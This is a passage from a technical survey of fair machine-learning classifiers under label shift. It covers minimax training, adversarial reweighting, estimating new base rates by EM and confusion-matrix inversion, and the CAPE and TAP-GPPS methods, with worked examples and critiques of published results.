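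Minimax training over too wide an interval can give worse results than ordinary training. On a dataset of Australian credit applications, the network trained for every possible base rate had a largest regret of 0.64 within the specified range, compared with 0.03 for the ordinary network, because protecting against implausible rates reduced its accuracy at plausible ones.

### Finding the worst rate during training

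The minimax rule requires the least favourable rate, which the designer rarely knows in advance. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues search for it while they train the network, by repeating three steps:

1. Train the network for the current estimate of the class proportions. The learning rate for each class is multiplied by the ratio of its estimated proportion to its proportion in the training data, which has the same effect as changing the data.
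2. Measure the network's regret on each class.
3. Increase the estimated proportion of any class whose regret is above the average, and reduce the others.

When label rates are known only to within an interval, the method adds a penalty that keeps the estimated proportions within that interval. It also requires the best achievable loss at each end of the interval, because regret is measured relative to those losses.

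If the curve E has a kink at its highest point, several classifiers tie for best at the least favourable rate, and perhaps none of them is minimax. In an example from the same paper, two thresholds tie at a base rate of 0.5, and as the base rate rises, the error of one increases and the error of the other decreases. Choosing between them at random for each person, with suitable probabilities, gives a constant error lower than either threshold's worst error.

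Kinks are unavoidable when the features take a limited number of values, because only finitely many classifiers are possible. *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions* proves that the curve estimated from such data is piecewise linear. Its algorithm moves the class proportions in the direction that raises the lowest achievable loss, then projects them back into the intervals set by the user. The algorithm converges at a known rate. Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre (2020), in *Minimax Classifier with Box Constraint on the Priors*, applied the same approach to the Framingham heart data. They divided numerical measurements into bands and expected experts to supply the limits on the class proportions. This is very close to the hospital's problem, except that it has one set of class proportions instead of one for each group. A related method, *Softmin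 Discrete Minimax Classifier for Imbalanced Classes and Prior Probability Shifts*, uses randomised decisions to make the losses on the different classes nearly equal, and can be attached to a neural network that is already trained.

In *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020) use robust optimisation to train a single image classifier to withstand a broad family of changes in the label distribution. They want a single classifier because many users have no unlabelled data from the place where they will deploy it and can't retrain for each new place. Their method improved performance under label shift on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled images.

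Large neural networks cause further trouble, which Choi and Seo (2025), in *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets*, try to fix. A large network can fit its training data perfectly. Its measured error is then zero on every class, so the third step above has nothing to respond to. Giving a class more weight also achieves little, because any multiple of a loss near zero is still near zero. Choi and Seo train on one part of the data and measure errors on another. Instead of weighting the loss, they add

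τ·(ln(training proportion) − ln(target proportion))

to the network's output for each class during training. With τ = 1, they prove that an ideally trained network then gives the correct probabilities for the target proportions. They also change the search. With few examples of a rare class, its estimated error is unreliable, so they move the proportions towards whichever class has the highest error and disregard the size of the difference. Their method allows any class proportions at all, with no interval and no fairness requirement.

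A designer with a well-calibrated binary classifier can avoid most of this. Label shift doesn't change the ROC curve, so the designer can train once, measure the FPR and FNR at each threshold on held-out data, and pick the threshold with the lowest worst-case error or regret. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues outline a similar shortcut and warn that it depends on how accurate the original probabilities are.

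### What an adversary can attack

With two groups, minimax training for accuracy can create unfairness. If the groups' shares are fixed and the classifier may use group membership, the overall error is a weighted sum of the groups' errors, and both errors can reach their maximum at the same time. Minimax training therefore solves each group's problem separately. Suppose both groups have the scores in the Gaussian example, with a base rate between 0.1 and 0.4 for group 0 and between 0.3 and 0.5 for group 1. The minimax thresholds are 1.20 for group 0 and 1 for group 1. Group 0 then has a TPR of 0.79 and an FPR of 0.11, while group 1 has a TPR of 0.84 and an FPR of 0.16. These differences violate equalized odds, as they did when a developer retuned the groups' thresholds separately.

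Fair minimax training therefore needs an explicit fairness term. Papers differ in whether the imaginary adversary who chooses the deployment conditions tries to raise the loss, the fairness gap or both. If the adversary targets only the loss, a classifier can have a small worst-case loss and a small fairness gap in training but no guarantee of fairness after a shift. A classifier trained against an adversary that targets only the gap may become very inaccurate.

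The range of changes allowed to the adversary also matters. A designer who trusts the assumption of label shift within groups needs protection only against changes in π_0 and π_1. If the adversary can change more than that, the designer sacrifices performance to protect against shifts that the assumption rules out.

### Reweighting every person in the training data

Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, let the adversary attack both loss and fairness. An existing fair classifier had a parity gap of at most 0.02 on training data from COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, but they found a reweighting of the same data that raised the gap to at least 0.2. Each feature had almost the same distribution in both versions, so an ordinary check for changes in the data could easily miss the difference.

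Their formulation gives each of the n people in the training data a weight w_i, with the weights adding up to 1. The problem is to

choose h to minimise max over w of loss(h, w), subject to gap(h, w) ≤ ε for every w

where both the loss and the fairness gap use the weighted data. The adversary can choose one set of weights to raise the loss and a different set to break fairness.

An outer loop deals with the loss:

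1. Give everyone the same weight and find a fair classifier for those weights.
2. Increase the weights of the people whom the classifier gets wrong, keeping the total at 1.
3. Find a fair classifier with a low loss at the new weights.
4. Repeat many times, then return a random mixture of all the classifiers found.

Each "fair classifier" must be fair at every possible set of weights, including those that the outer loop has not tried. An inner algorithm finds it as follows:

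1. Take the current classifier and search for the weights at which its fairness gap is largest. The gap is a ratio of weighted sums, which makes the search awkward, but once the groups' total weights are fixed it becomes a linear program. The algorithm solves one program for each point on a grid of group totals and keeps the worst result.
2. If that gap is above the tolerance, add a penalty for the violation.
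3. Convert the penalties into a cost of accepting each person. In the group with the higher weighted acceptance rate, acceptance becomes more expensive, especially for people with large weights. In the other group it becomes cheaper.
4. Train a classifier that minimises the total cost, using the penalties from every earlier round so that the result does not swing back and forth.
5. After T rounds, return a random mixture of the classifiers from all of them.

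Even after rounding, there are far too many possible sets of weights to list. The inner algorithm avoids listing them all by adding at most one set per round to the list of penalties.

Mandal and colleagues prove that if T is of order n/ε², the mixture's fairness gap is at most 2ε at every set of weights, and its loss is within a multiple of ε of the best possible. As printed, the theorem compares the loss with that of the best classifier, fair or unfair. That can't be right in general, so the comparison must be with the best classifier that meets the fairness requirement.

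### Why the full guarantee is too strong

Taken literally, the requirement leaves hardly any useful classifiers under demographic parity. Suppose a classifier accepts at least one person in group 0 and rejects at least one in group 1. The adversary can put all of group 0's weight on the accepted person and all of group 1's on the rejected one, which makes the parity gap 1. Only a classifier that accepts everybody or rejects everybody avoids this. Randomising decisions helps very little, because any two people from different groups must still have acceptance probabilities within ε of each other.

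Equalized odds is slightly easier to satisfy, since the adversary can only compare examples with the same label. A classifier that makes no mistakes on the training data satisfies it. But if a deterministic classifier accepts some positives in one group and rejects some in the other, the adversary can again produce a TPR gap of 1. Under label shift within groups, the same classifier could satisfy equalized odds perfectly.

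The experiments used a weaker adversary, who could change each person's weight by at most a fraction ε and could not change the groups' shares. This adversary is still stronger than one who controls only base rates. In the running example, each group has an acceptance rate of 0.35. With ε = 0.2, the adversary can move the rates to 0.42 and 0.28, a gap of 0.14, by giving more weight to accepted people in group 0 and less to accepted people in group 1. An adversary who controls only base rates must give the same weight to everyone in a group who has the same label. That adversary can move the base rates only from 0.25 to 0.30 in group 0 and from 0.30 to 0.24 in group 1, which changes the acceptance rates to 0.38 and 0.32, a gap of 0.06.

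### Experiments with reweighted data

Mandal and colleagues used versions of four datasets, each with about 2,000 records: Adult, COMPAS, Communities and Crime, and a dataset of law students. They compared their method with ordinary logistic regression and with three fair methods, one that changes the data, one that changes the training and one that changes the finished decisions. For each classifier, they computed the weights within the allowed range that made it most unfair, then averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

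As the allowed change in weights grew, the fairness gap rose more slowly for their method than for the others on most datasets, under both demographic parity and equalized odds. Accuracy on the original, unweighted test data fell by at most 5% to 10%. On the same data, their method's fairness gap was almost the same as the other methods', except on COMPAS, where the difference was up to 12%.

These results support the method as a practical technique, but not the theorem. The theorem calls for n/ε² rounds, before any constant factor, which is roughly 500,000 with about 1,280 training records and a tolerance of 0.05. The experiments used 5 rounds for demographic parity and 10 for equalized odds. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the slower rise in the gap that Mandal and colleagues observed on four small datasets, and a user with different data can't assume it.

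### An interval for the difference between base rates

Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, come closer to base-rate intervals. They study changes in the correlation between label and group. If the overall base rate and the groups' shares stay the same, this correlation is proportional to

c = π_1 − π_0

The user supplies an interval for c, from α to β. The value of c matters because demographic parity and equalized odds can conflict. Roh and colleagues prove that if a classifier has gaps of at most ε under both criteria, then |c|·|J| ≤ 2ε in either group.

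Their method changes the training data before an existing fair algorithm uses it. Let q be the share of the training data in each combination of label and group. The method looks for new shares q′ that

minimise Σ (q′ − q)², subject to α ≤ π′_1 − π′_0 ≤ β

with further limits on how much the overall base rate and the groups' shares can change. Because this problem is not convex, the method solves a convex approximation, draws a new training sample with the resulting shares, and trains on that.

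Given an interval, the method selects the mix of data closest to the original, so it prepares for the mildest shift in the interval instead of the worst, which minimax training would use. In the running example, c is 0.05. If the user gives an interval from 0.10 to 0.20, the method will resample until c is 0.10, and the classifier will be unprepared for 0.20. If the interval runs from 0 to 0.20, the method will leave the data unchanged because the interval already contains the training value. Greater uncertainty can therefore mean less protection, the reverse of what happens in minimax training. This also explains why the method does at least as well as ordinary fair training when there is no information about the shift, a result that Roh and colleagues present as reassuring.

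When the interval is narrow and correct, resampling works well. In their main experiments, Roh and colleagues gave the method the exact new value of c, which was half the training value. They measured unfairness as the largest difference between one group's acceptance rate and the whole population's. Resampling reduced the unfairness of FairBatch, one of their earlier methods, from 0.048 to 0.003 on synthetic data and from 0.038 to 0.027 on COMPAS. When c shrank to a tenth of its training value on the synthetic data, unfairness was 0.108 without resampling and 0.003 with it. The benefit was less consistent when the classifier had to meet demographic parity and equalized odds together. For one algorithm on COMPAS, resampling slightly increased the larger of the two gaps, from 0.111 to 0.117.

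The method also tolerated some error in c. When the true c was 60% of its training value, the method improved FairBatch's fairness on the synthetic data as long as the user specified more than about 30%, and it improved accuracy at every value tested. This is useful evidence of robustness, but it comes from a simulation and does not bound the worst-case gap.

If the classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly, the designer can calculate such a limit from an interval for c alone. The worst parity gap is then |J| times the larger of |α| and |β|. If equalized odds does not hold exactly, the gap also depends on the two base rates themselves, so the designer needs an interval for each.

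### Other adversaries

Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn (2023) developed f-FERM, a training method that penalises statistical dependence between decisions and group membership. In the robust version, an adversary changes the joint distribution of decisions and groups, within a set distance of the observed one, to increase the fairness penalty but not the accuracy loss. Since the distance applies to decisions and groups, a user with a forecast of base rates would first have to translate it into changes in acceptance rates, which depend on the classifier's TPR and FPR. Training converges in theory, but a penalty does not guarantee that the fairness gap will stay below a chosen limit.

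*Robust Fairness Under Covariate Shift* (Rezaei et al., 2021) assumes covariate shift instead of label shift. The designer knows the features of people in the new population but not their labels. The adversary chooses those labels to make the predictor perform badly, but they must be consistent with statistics from the training data. The predictor has to satisfy the fairness requirement on the new population. The covariate shift assumption fits the lender whose applicants' incomes have risen, but not the hospital, where a patient with given symptoms is now more likely to have the disease.

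| Method | What may change | What the adversary attacks | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues | Class proportions, within intervals | Regret | Smallest largest regret, if training succeeds; no fairness |
| Mandal and colleagues | The weight of every training example | Loss and fairness | A limit on the gap at every weighting, after enough rounds |
| Roh and colleagues | Difference between base rates, within an interval | Nothing | No worst-case limit |
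| Robust f-FERM | Joint distribution of decisions and groups | Fairness penalty | Convergence of training |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Features, with unknown labels | Loss | Robust predictions if covariate shift holds |

### Intervals on each group's base rate

None of the fairness methods in the table solves the design problem with a separate interval for each group's base rate, although that problem is easier than Mandal and colleagues' version. The loss and the signed parity gap D are both linear in the base rates, so a limit on either one that holds at the four corners of U holds throughout U. The designer can therefore impose each limit at the four corners instead of at infinitely many points.

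Suppose the designer has trained K candidate classifiers, h_1 to h_K, for instance by varying the thresholds and the training weights. A mixture uses candidate k with probability α_k. The designer can then solve

choose z and α_1, …, α_K to minimise z, subject at every corner π of U to

Σ_k α_k·L(h_k, π) ≤ z

−ε ≤ Σ_k α_k·D(h_k, π) ≤ ε

where the α's are non-negative and add up to 1. This is a linear program with 12 corner conditions for two groups, which standard software solves almost instantly. Its solution has the smallest worst-case loss of any mixture of the candidates whose parity gap is at most ε throughout U. For minimax regret, the designer subtracts the best achievable loss at each corner from L, and the corners are still sufficient because regret is convex in the base rates.

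The quality of the result depends on the candidate classifiers. One way to generate better ones, suggested by Mandal and colleagues' algorithm, is to train a new classifier against the worst corner in each round, giving everyone with the same label and group the same weight so that the adversary controls only base rates. The limits also apply to estimated TPRs and FPRs, so a careful designer would reduce ε to allow for sampling error, as with the corner formula.

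The Gaussian example has an exact solution. Both groups have the same size and the same score distributions, their base rates can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, and the parity gap must be at most 0.10. The base rates can differ by up to 0.30, so with a shared threshold the worst gap is 0.30·J. To meet the parity limit, J can therefore be at most one third.

| Requirement | Threshold in both groups | TPR | FPR | Largest error | Largest parity gap |
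|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds, or no fairness requirement | 1.20 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.154 | 0.20 |
| Parity gap of at most 0.10 | 2.41 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.268 | 0.10 |

Separate thresholds or random mixtures do no better than the shared threshold of 2.41 in this symmetrical case. To keep acceptance rates within ten percentage points of each other at every allowed pair of base rates, the classifier has to miss about two-thirds of positives. A better training algorithm can't avoid this, because the limit on J comes from the width of the intervals and the tolerance. The designer can only relax the tolerance, choose another criterion or learn more about the new base rates.

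## Estimating the new base rates and adjusting the classifier

The last classifier in the previous section missed about two-thirds of positives because its designer knew only that each base rate would lie between 0.1 and 0.4. A designer who learns the actual rates can do much better. The table compares the cautious threshold of 2.41 with thresholds chosen for the actual rates, using the same Gaussian scores and the same limit of 0.10 on the parity gap.

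| Actual base rates | Thresholds | Positives found | Error | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 2.41 in both groups | 34% | 17.1% | 0 |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 1.55 in both groups | 67% | 12.7% | 0 |
| 0.10 and 0.40 | 2.41 in both groups | 34% | 17.1% | 0.10 |
| 0.10 and 0.40 | 1.43 and 1.87 | 71% and 55% | 14.7% | 0.10 |

Knowing the base rates lets the classifier find far more positives at the same parity gap, even at the worst pair of rates. The designer can't know the rates exactly, but new people's features carry information about them before anyone learns those people's outcomes.

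### Inverting the confusion matrix

Under label shift within groups, a group's acceptance rate is FPR_a + π_a·J_a, and only π_a can change. The designer can measure TPR and FPR on old labelled data, observe the acceptance rate among new people, and solve for the base rate:

π_a = (AR_a − FPR_a) / J_a

Suppose the classifier in the running example now accepts 41% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. The estimates are

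group 0: (0.41 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.35

group 1: (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.50 = 0.20

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends this to any number of labels. It uses a confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each prediction to cases with each true label. Multiplying this matrix by the unknown label frequencies gives the prediction frequencies. The designer can observe the prediction frequencies, and multiplying them by the inverse of the matrix recovers the label frequencies. The classifier may be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated as long as the matrix has an inverse, which for two labels means that J is not zero. Every label in the new data must also occur in the training data.

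In their example, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia during training, and the classifier flags 0.1% of X-rays. The following January, it flags 5%. If it detects half of all cases, its FPR must be about 0.05%, and the formula gives a January pneumonia rate of about 9.9%, roughly twice the share of patients flagged.

The estimate is less precise than the acceptance rate behind it, because the formula divides any sampling error by J. With m new people in the group, its standard error is roughly

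√(AR·(1 − AR)/m) / J

even if TPR and FPR are known perfectly. For group 0, 500 new people give a 95% margin of about ±0.07, only slightly narrower than the original forecast of ±0.10. With 5,000 people the margin is about ±0.02. If J were 0.2 instead of 0.6, the margin with 500 people would be about ±0.22, so a weak classifier is a poor instrument for measuring base rates.

### Expectation-maximisation

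The confusion-matrix method uses only the classifier's decisions. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for estimating quantities when some data are missing, uses the predicted probabilities too. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, apply it as follows:

1. Start with the training base rate as the estimate.
2. Correct each new person's predicted probability for the current estimate, using Bayes' rule.
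3. Average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose a classifier gives everyone a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2 of being positive, and both values are correct at the training base rate of 50%. Among new people, 30% receive 0.8 and 70% receive 0.2. The average is 0.38, but the probabilities are calibrated for a base rate of 50%. Correcting them for a base rate of 0.38 reduces the average to 0.31, correcting them for 0.31 reduces it to 0.26, and further rounds converge to 0.17. The confusion-matrix formula gives the same answer, (0.30 − 0.20)/0.60, because this classifier has only two possible outputs. With a finer range of probabilities, the two methods usually give different estimates.

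Each round increases the likelihood of the new data. The log-likelihood is concave in the base rate, so a local maximum is also the global one. This resolves the concern, raised by Saerens and colleagues, that the procedure might stop at a local maximum.

They tested both methods on Ringnorm, an artificial dataset, with a neural network trained on equal numbers of cases from each class. The estimates below are averages over ten runs with 1,000 new cases each.

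| True base rate | EM | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

Both methods gave estimates too close to the training rate of 50%. The confusion matrix method probably did so partly because the researchers computed the matrix on the network's training data, where the network makes fewer mistakes than on new cases. Lipton and colleagues avoid this by using held-out data, so the comparison is probably biased in favor of EM.

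Rough estimates were still useful. At a true rate of 10%, correcting the network's probabilities with the EM estimate raised its accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, and correcting them with the true rate would have raised it to 94.0%.

EM needs good probabilities to start from. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) reports that in one setting on CIFAR-100, a simple recalibration cut EM's median squared error from 1.80 to 0.41. EM tended to beat the confusion-matrix methods when the recalibration included a separate adjustment for each class. Zhang's *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proposes a method that updates the base rate after each new case, and it outperformed EM on two image datasets. Asiaee and Aryan found little difference between EM and the confusion matrix in their fairness experiments. They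 recommend EM for well-calibrated models and the confusion matrix for others.

### Separate estimates for each group

Changes in different groups' base rates can cancel out in the overall rate, so the designer needs a separate estimate for each group. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, model the new base rate as a function of chosen features and fit the model by EM. If the only feature is binary, such as sex, this amounts to running EM separately in each group. With many small groups, the model can pool information across them, but its estimates will be wrong if the base rates don't change in the way it assumes.

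They tested it on the hospital records of 33,166 intensive-care patients. In one test, they resampled the data so that 10% of patients in each age group had chronic lung disease in the training data, while 10% of younger patients and 80% of older ones had it in the new data. Balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR, was 0.52 without correction, 0.64 with EM on the whole population and 0.84 with their method.

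Most of that improvement probably came from age alone. If the age groups are equally large, predicting the disease for every older patient and no younger one gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.85. Using accurate base rates can therefore make decisions depend more on group membership, and a designer who wants equal acceptance rates has to impose that constraint separately.

### Correcting the predicted probabilities

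Suppose a calibrated model gives a person in group a with features x a probability p of being positive. By Bayes' rule, the odds in training are

p/(1 − p) = [π_a/(1 − π_a)] · [P(x | Y = 1, a) / P(x | Y = 0, a)]

Under label shift within groups, the second factor stays fixed. If the base rate changes to π′_a, the new probability p′ satisfies

p′/(1 − p′) = [p/(1 − p)] · [π′_a/(1 − π′_a)] / [π_a/(1 − π_a)]

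Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

log-odds(p′) = log-odds(p) + c_a, where c_a = log-odds(π′_a) − log-odds(π_a)

The constant c_a is the same for everyone in group a. In the running example, c_a is about +0.48 for group 0 if its base rate rises from 0.25 to 0.35, and about −0.54 for group 1 if its base rate falls from 0.30 to 0.20. A probability of 50% then becomes 62% in group 0 and 37% in group 1.

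The correction applies the same constant to everyone in a group, so it never changes their order within the group. It changes only how they compare with people in other groups and with a fixed cut-off. If the original probabilities were calibrated within each group, the corrected ones are calibrated for the new population.

The same estimates can correct other statements of uncertainty, such as prediction sets, which list several possible labels and should include the true one with a stated probability. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, tested this on wine-quality data with an artificial shift. The uncorrected sets included the true label less often than stated. Reweighting by estimated label frequencies corrected most of the shortfall, but worked slightly less well than reweighting by the true frequencies.

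### CAPE and proportional equality

Biswas and Mukherjee (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*, want acceptance rates to follow base rates. Their criterion, proportional equality, requires the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates to match the ratio of their base rates. The violation is

|π_0/π_1 − AR_0/AR_1|

Under this criterion, if 15% of one group and 40% of the other are positive, the first group's acceptance rate should be 0.375 times the second's. That ratio would fail the four-fifths rule, so the criterion does not help an organisation whose acceptance rates must be nearly equal. It suits someone who thinks that a group with a higher proportion of positives should have a higher acceptance rate.

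Their method, CAPE, trains separately on each group:

1. Resample the group's training data to contain 5% positives, then 15%, and so on up to 95%, and train one classifier on each of the ten samples.
2. When new people arrive, estimate the group's base rate from their features.
3. Apply all ten classifiers and keep the one whose acceptance rate is closest to the estimated base rate.

Training for a different prevalence has much the same effect as shifting the log-odds of a single calibrated model, so the ten classifiers are a coarse version of the correction above.

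CAPE's selection rule minimises the prevalence difference, |π_a − AR_a|, with the estimate in place of the true base rate. This difference is zero when the numbers of false positives and false negatives are equal. Biswas and Mukherjee prove that for the selected classifier

|π_a − AR_a| ≤ δ_1 + δ_2 + ε/2

where δ_1 bounds the error in the estimated base rate, ε is the spacing between the prepared prevalences, and δ_2 bounds how far each classifier's acceptance rate is from the prevalence it was prepared for. With a spacing of 0.1, δ_1 = 0.03 and δ_2 = 0.04, the limit is 0.12.

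As stated, the theorem requires δ_2 to be small for all ten classifiers. This is unrealistic, because an accurate classifier prepared for 5% positives will accept far more than 5% of a group in which half the people are positive. However, the proof still works if the condition holds only for the classifier prepared for the prevalence nearest to the estimate, and this weaker condition is plausible.

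Small prevalence differences do not guarantee proportional equality, because the criterion compares ratios. If two groups have base rates of 0.10 and 0.05 and acceptance rates of 0.12 and 0.03, each acceptance rate is within 0.02 of its base rate, but the ratio of base rates is 2 and the ratio of acceptance rates is 4. Small differences do not guarantee accuracy either, since accepting a random 30% of a group in which 30% are positive gives a difference of zero.

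### Tests of CAPE

On synthetic data with base rates of 50% in training, CAPE generally outperformed an ordinary classifier after a substantial shift. When the rates moved to 20% and 80%, CAPE's accuracy in the two groups was 89% and 91%, compared with 86% and 88% for the ordinary classifier. Its violation of proportional equality was 0.012, compared with 0.140 for the ordinary classifier.

For a more realistic test, Biswas and Mukherjee trained on COMPAS defendants screened in 2013 and tested on those screened in 2014. The recorded reoffending rate rose from 33% to 64% among white defendants and from 49% to 71% among Black defendants. CAPE's estimates of the new rates were 59% for white defendants and 64% for Black defendants. In the table, the acceptance rate is the share of defendants the classifier predicts will reoffend, and each pair lists white defendants first.

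| | Ordinary classifier | CAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.552 and 0.684 | 0.640 and 0.694 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.284 and 0.542 | 0.612 and 0.623 |
| TPR | 0.371 and 0.660 | 0.698 and 0.725 |
| FPR | 0.132 and 0.259 | 0.461 and 0.380 |
| Violation of proportional equality | 0.376 | 0.082 |

CAPE was fairer by its own criterion, and the groups' error rates were closer. But it didn't separate reoffenders from others any better, since J stayed at 0.24 for white defendants and fell from 0.40 to 0.35 for Black defendants. The main change was that it predicted reoffending more often. Among white defendants who did not reoffend, the share it flagged rose from 13% to 46%, which is a serious harm if a flag can keep someone in jail.

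A test on US medical-expenditure surveys from 2015 and 2016 shows that some of CAPE's benefit is unrelated to shift. One group's base rate stayed at 25.3% and the other's fell only from 12.4% to 11.7%, yet CAPE reduced the violation from 0.483 to 0.135. The ordinary classifier had accepted under 4% of either group, so any method that matched acceptance rates to base rates would have helped. A version of CAPE that considered one person at a time had larger prevalence differences in both groups but a smaller violation, 0.049, which illustrates the weakness of using prevalence difference to control the violation.

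### How TAP-GPPS works

TAP-GPPS, the method that Asiaee and Aryan propose, aims for demographic parity in the new population. It has six steps:

1. Train a model on the old data and calibrate its probabilities.
2. Estimate each group's new base rate from unlabelled data, by EM or by inverting the confusion matrix.
3. Add the constant c_a to the log-odds of everyone in group a.
4. For each acceptance rate γ on a grid, find the threshold in each group that accepts a share γ of the new people.
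5. Estimate the overall error at each γ from the old TPRs and FPRs and the new base rates.
6. Choose the γ with the lowest estimated error among those that keep the parity gap within the tolerance.

Raising a threshold can only lower the acceptance rate, so step 4 can find the right threshold by binary search. Step 5 relies on each threshold's TPR and FPR staying fixed when base rates shift, which lets the designer compare classifiers without new labels.

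### Results of TAP-GPPS

Asiaee and Aryan tested TAP-GPPS on the synthetic data with swapped base rates described earlier. The table gives averages over ten runs. The simple method adjusts the thresholds to equalise acceptance rates but does not correct the probabilities. The last method tunes the thresholds using labels from the new population.

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic-parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Predictive-value gap |
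|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 82.7% | 0.106 | 0.029 | 0.144 |
| Simple threshold adjustment | 81.0% | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| TAP-GPPS with EM | 81.0% | 0.020 | 0.152 | 0.229 |
| TAP-GPPS with confusion matrix | 81.1% | 0.020 | 0.154 | 0.228 |
| Thresholds tuned with new labels | 81.8% | 0.037 | 0.104 | 0.196 |

TAP-GPPS removed about four-fifths of the parity gap and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, but simple threshold adjustment did almost the same. The difference of 0.003 is much smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.013 to 0.016. A near tie also follows from the algebra, because correcting the probabilities doesn't reorder people within a group. Accepting the top 35% of each group therefore selects the same people with or without the correction. Estimated base rates can improve only the choice of γ.

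The designer does not need to estimate the base rates to measure or restore demographic parity, because they can count acceptances directly. Counting is also more precise than calculating the acceptance rate from an estimated base rate. The estimates are useful for predicting accuracy and predictive value, which both depend on how many people are truly positive.

The wider gaps in equalized odds and predictive value come from imposing parity on groups with different base rates, so a better estimator would not remove them.

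Asiaee and Aryan also applied TAP-GPPS to the resampled Adult data described earlier.

| New base rates | Accuracy before and after | Parity gap before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 85.5% and 85.0% | 0.149 and 0.004 |
| 15% and 40% | 84.6% and 82.1% | 0.189 and 0.013 |
| 8% and 45% | Not reported, and 80.6% | 0.216 and 0.006 |

The method nearly eliminated the gap in all three settings. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points when the base rates were close and by 2.5 points when they were further apart. A larger loss of accuracy is unavoidable when base rates diverge, because even a perfect classifier would have to make mistakes to accept equal shares of groups with different base rates.

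These tests imposed label shift artificially. Asiaee and Aryan list COMPAS and the medical-expenditure surveys among their datasets but give no results for them, so there is no evidence yet of how TAP-GPPS performs under a natural shift.

### Unfair decisions before enough data arrive

An adaptive method can't correct a shift until it has data on some of the people affected. On Asiaee and Aryan's synthetic data, the parity gap fell below 0.05 with roughly 500 unlabelled records per group. A hospital that sees 20 patients a week from a small group would need 25 weeks to collect that many, and it could not undo the decisions it made in the meantime. If the base rate kept moving, the oldest records would also be out of date. As Lipton and colleagues describe, a longer window of past data gives a more precise but less current estimate.

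The designer can reduce the problem by first training a classifier for the whole forecast interval, then replacing that interval with a narrower confidence interval as data arrive. A statistical test can also prevent needless changes. Saerens and colleagues compare the likelihood of the new data under the estimated and training base rates, and adjust the classifier only if the estimated rates fit better by more than chance would explain. On Ringnorm, their test detected the shift in every run where the base rate had changed and gave no false alarms in the ten runs where it had not.

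### Estimates when features also shift

Estimated base rates can be badly wrong if features change within a label and group. Consider again the lender who accepts only high-income applicants. When the high-income share rises from 50% to 70%, the true base rate rises from 0.70 to 0.78, but the confusion-matrix formula gives

(0.70 − 0.167) / 0.476 = 1.12

An estimate of 112% is impossible, so we can at least tell that the assumption has failed. If the high-income share had risen only to 55%, the estimate would have been a believable 81%, although the true rate was 72%.

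González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, found a similar problem with product reviews. When only the share of positive reviews changed, EM's average error stayed below 0.05 even for extreme shifts. But when they trained on electronics reviews, tested on book reviews and kept the base rate at one half, EM's average error was 0.20. Averaging the classifier's uncorrected probabilities gave an error of only 0.065 in that test, but it had done very badly when the base rate changed. No method they tried was reliable under every kind of shift.

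In *RLSbench* (2023), a large comparison of methods, label-shift adjustments consistently helped even when features also changed somewhat, though the accuracy of the estimated label frequencies depended on how the features changed. Lipton and colleagues also suggest checking the label-shift assumption by reweighting the old data to the estimated base rates and comparing its features with those of the new people. A large difference is evidence against the assumption.

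A failed assumption may lead TAP-GPPS to choose a poor γ and underestimate its errors, but it does not prevent demographic parity. The method sets its thresholds from the acceptance rates of new people, so it can equalise those rates regardless of what has shifted, as long as later people resemble those used to set the thresholds.

### Access to group membership and legal limits

CAPE and TAP-GPPS both require each new person's group, which many organisations don't collect or aren't allowed to use. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, 2021) estimates a group's share of accepted and rejected people without identifying anyone's group, using the same kind of method that gives a base rate without labels. An auditor can then measure the parity gap, but a classifier still can't apply a group-specific threshold to someone whose group is unknown.

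Even when an organisation knows which group each person belongs to, the law may forbid it from treating the groups differently. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited US employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. TAP-GPPS does both, so an employer that used it to score applicants could break the law while trying to equalise selection rates. This prohibition does not cover a hospital's decisions about patients, where other discrimination laws are relevant.

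A designer can avoid group-specific scores and thresholds by using the estimates only in training. Lipton and colleagues retrain the classifier after weighting each example by the ratio of its label's new frequency to its old one. A designer can compute these weights separately for each group and retrain with a fairness constraint to get a single classifier that does not take group membership as an input. The designer still needs to know the group of each training example and of enough new people to estimate the base rates. This classifier will usually be less accurate than one with separate thresholds at the same parity gap, because it can respond to group differences only through the other features.

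## Do features keep the same distribution within each label and group?

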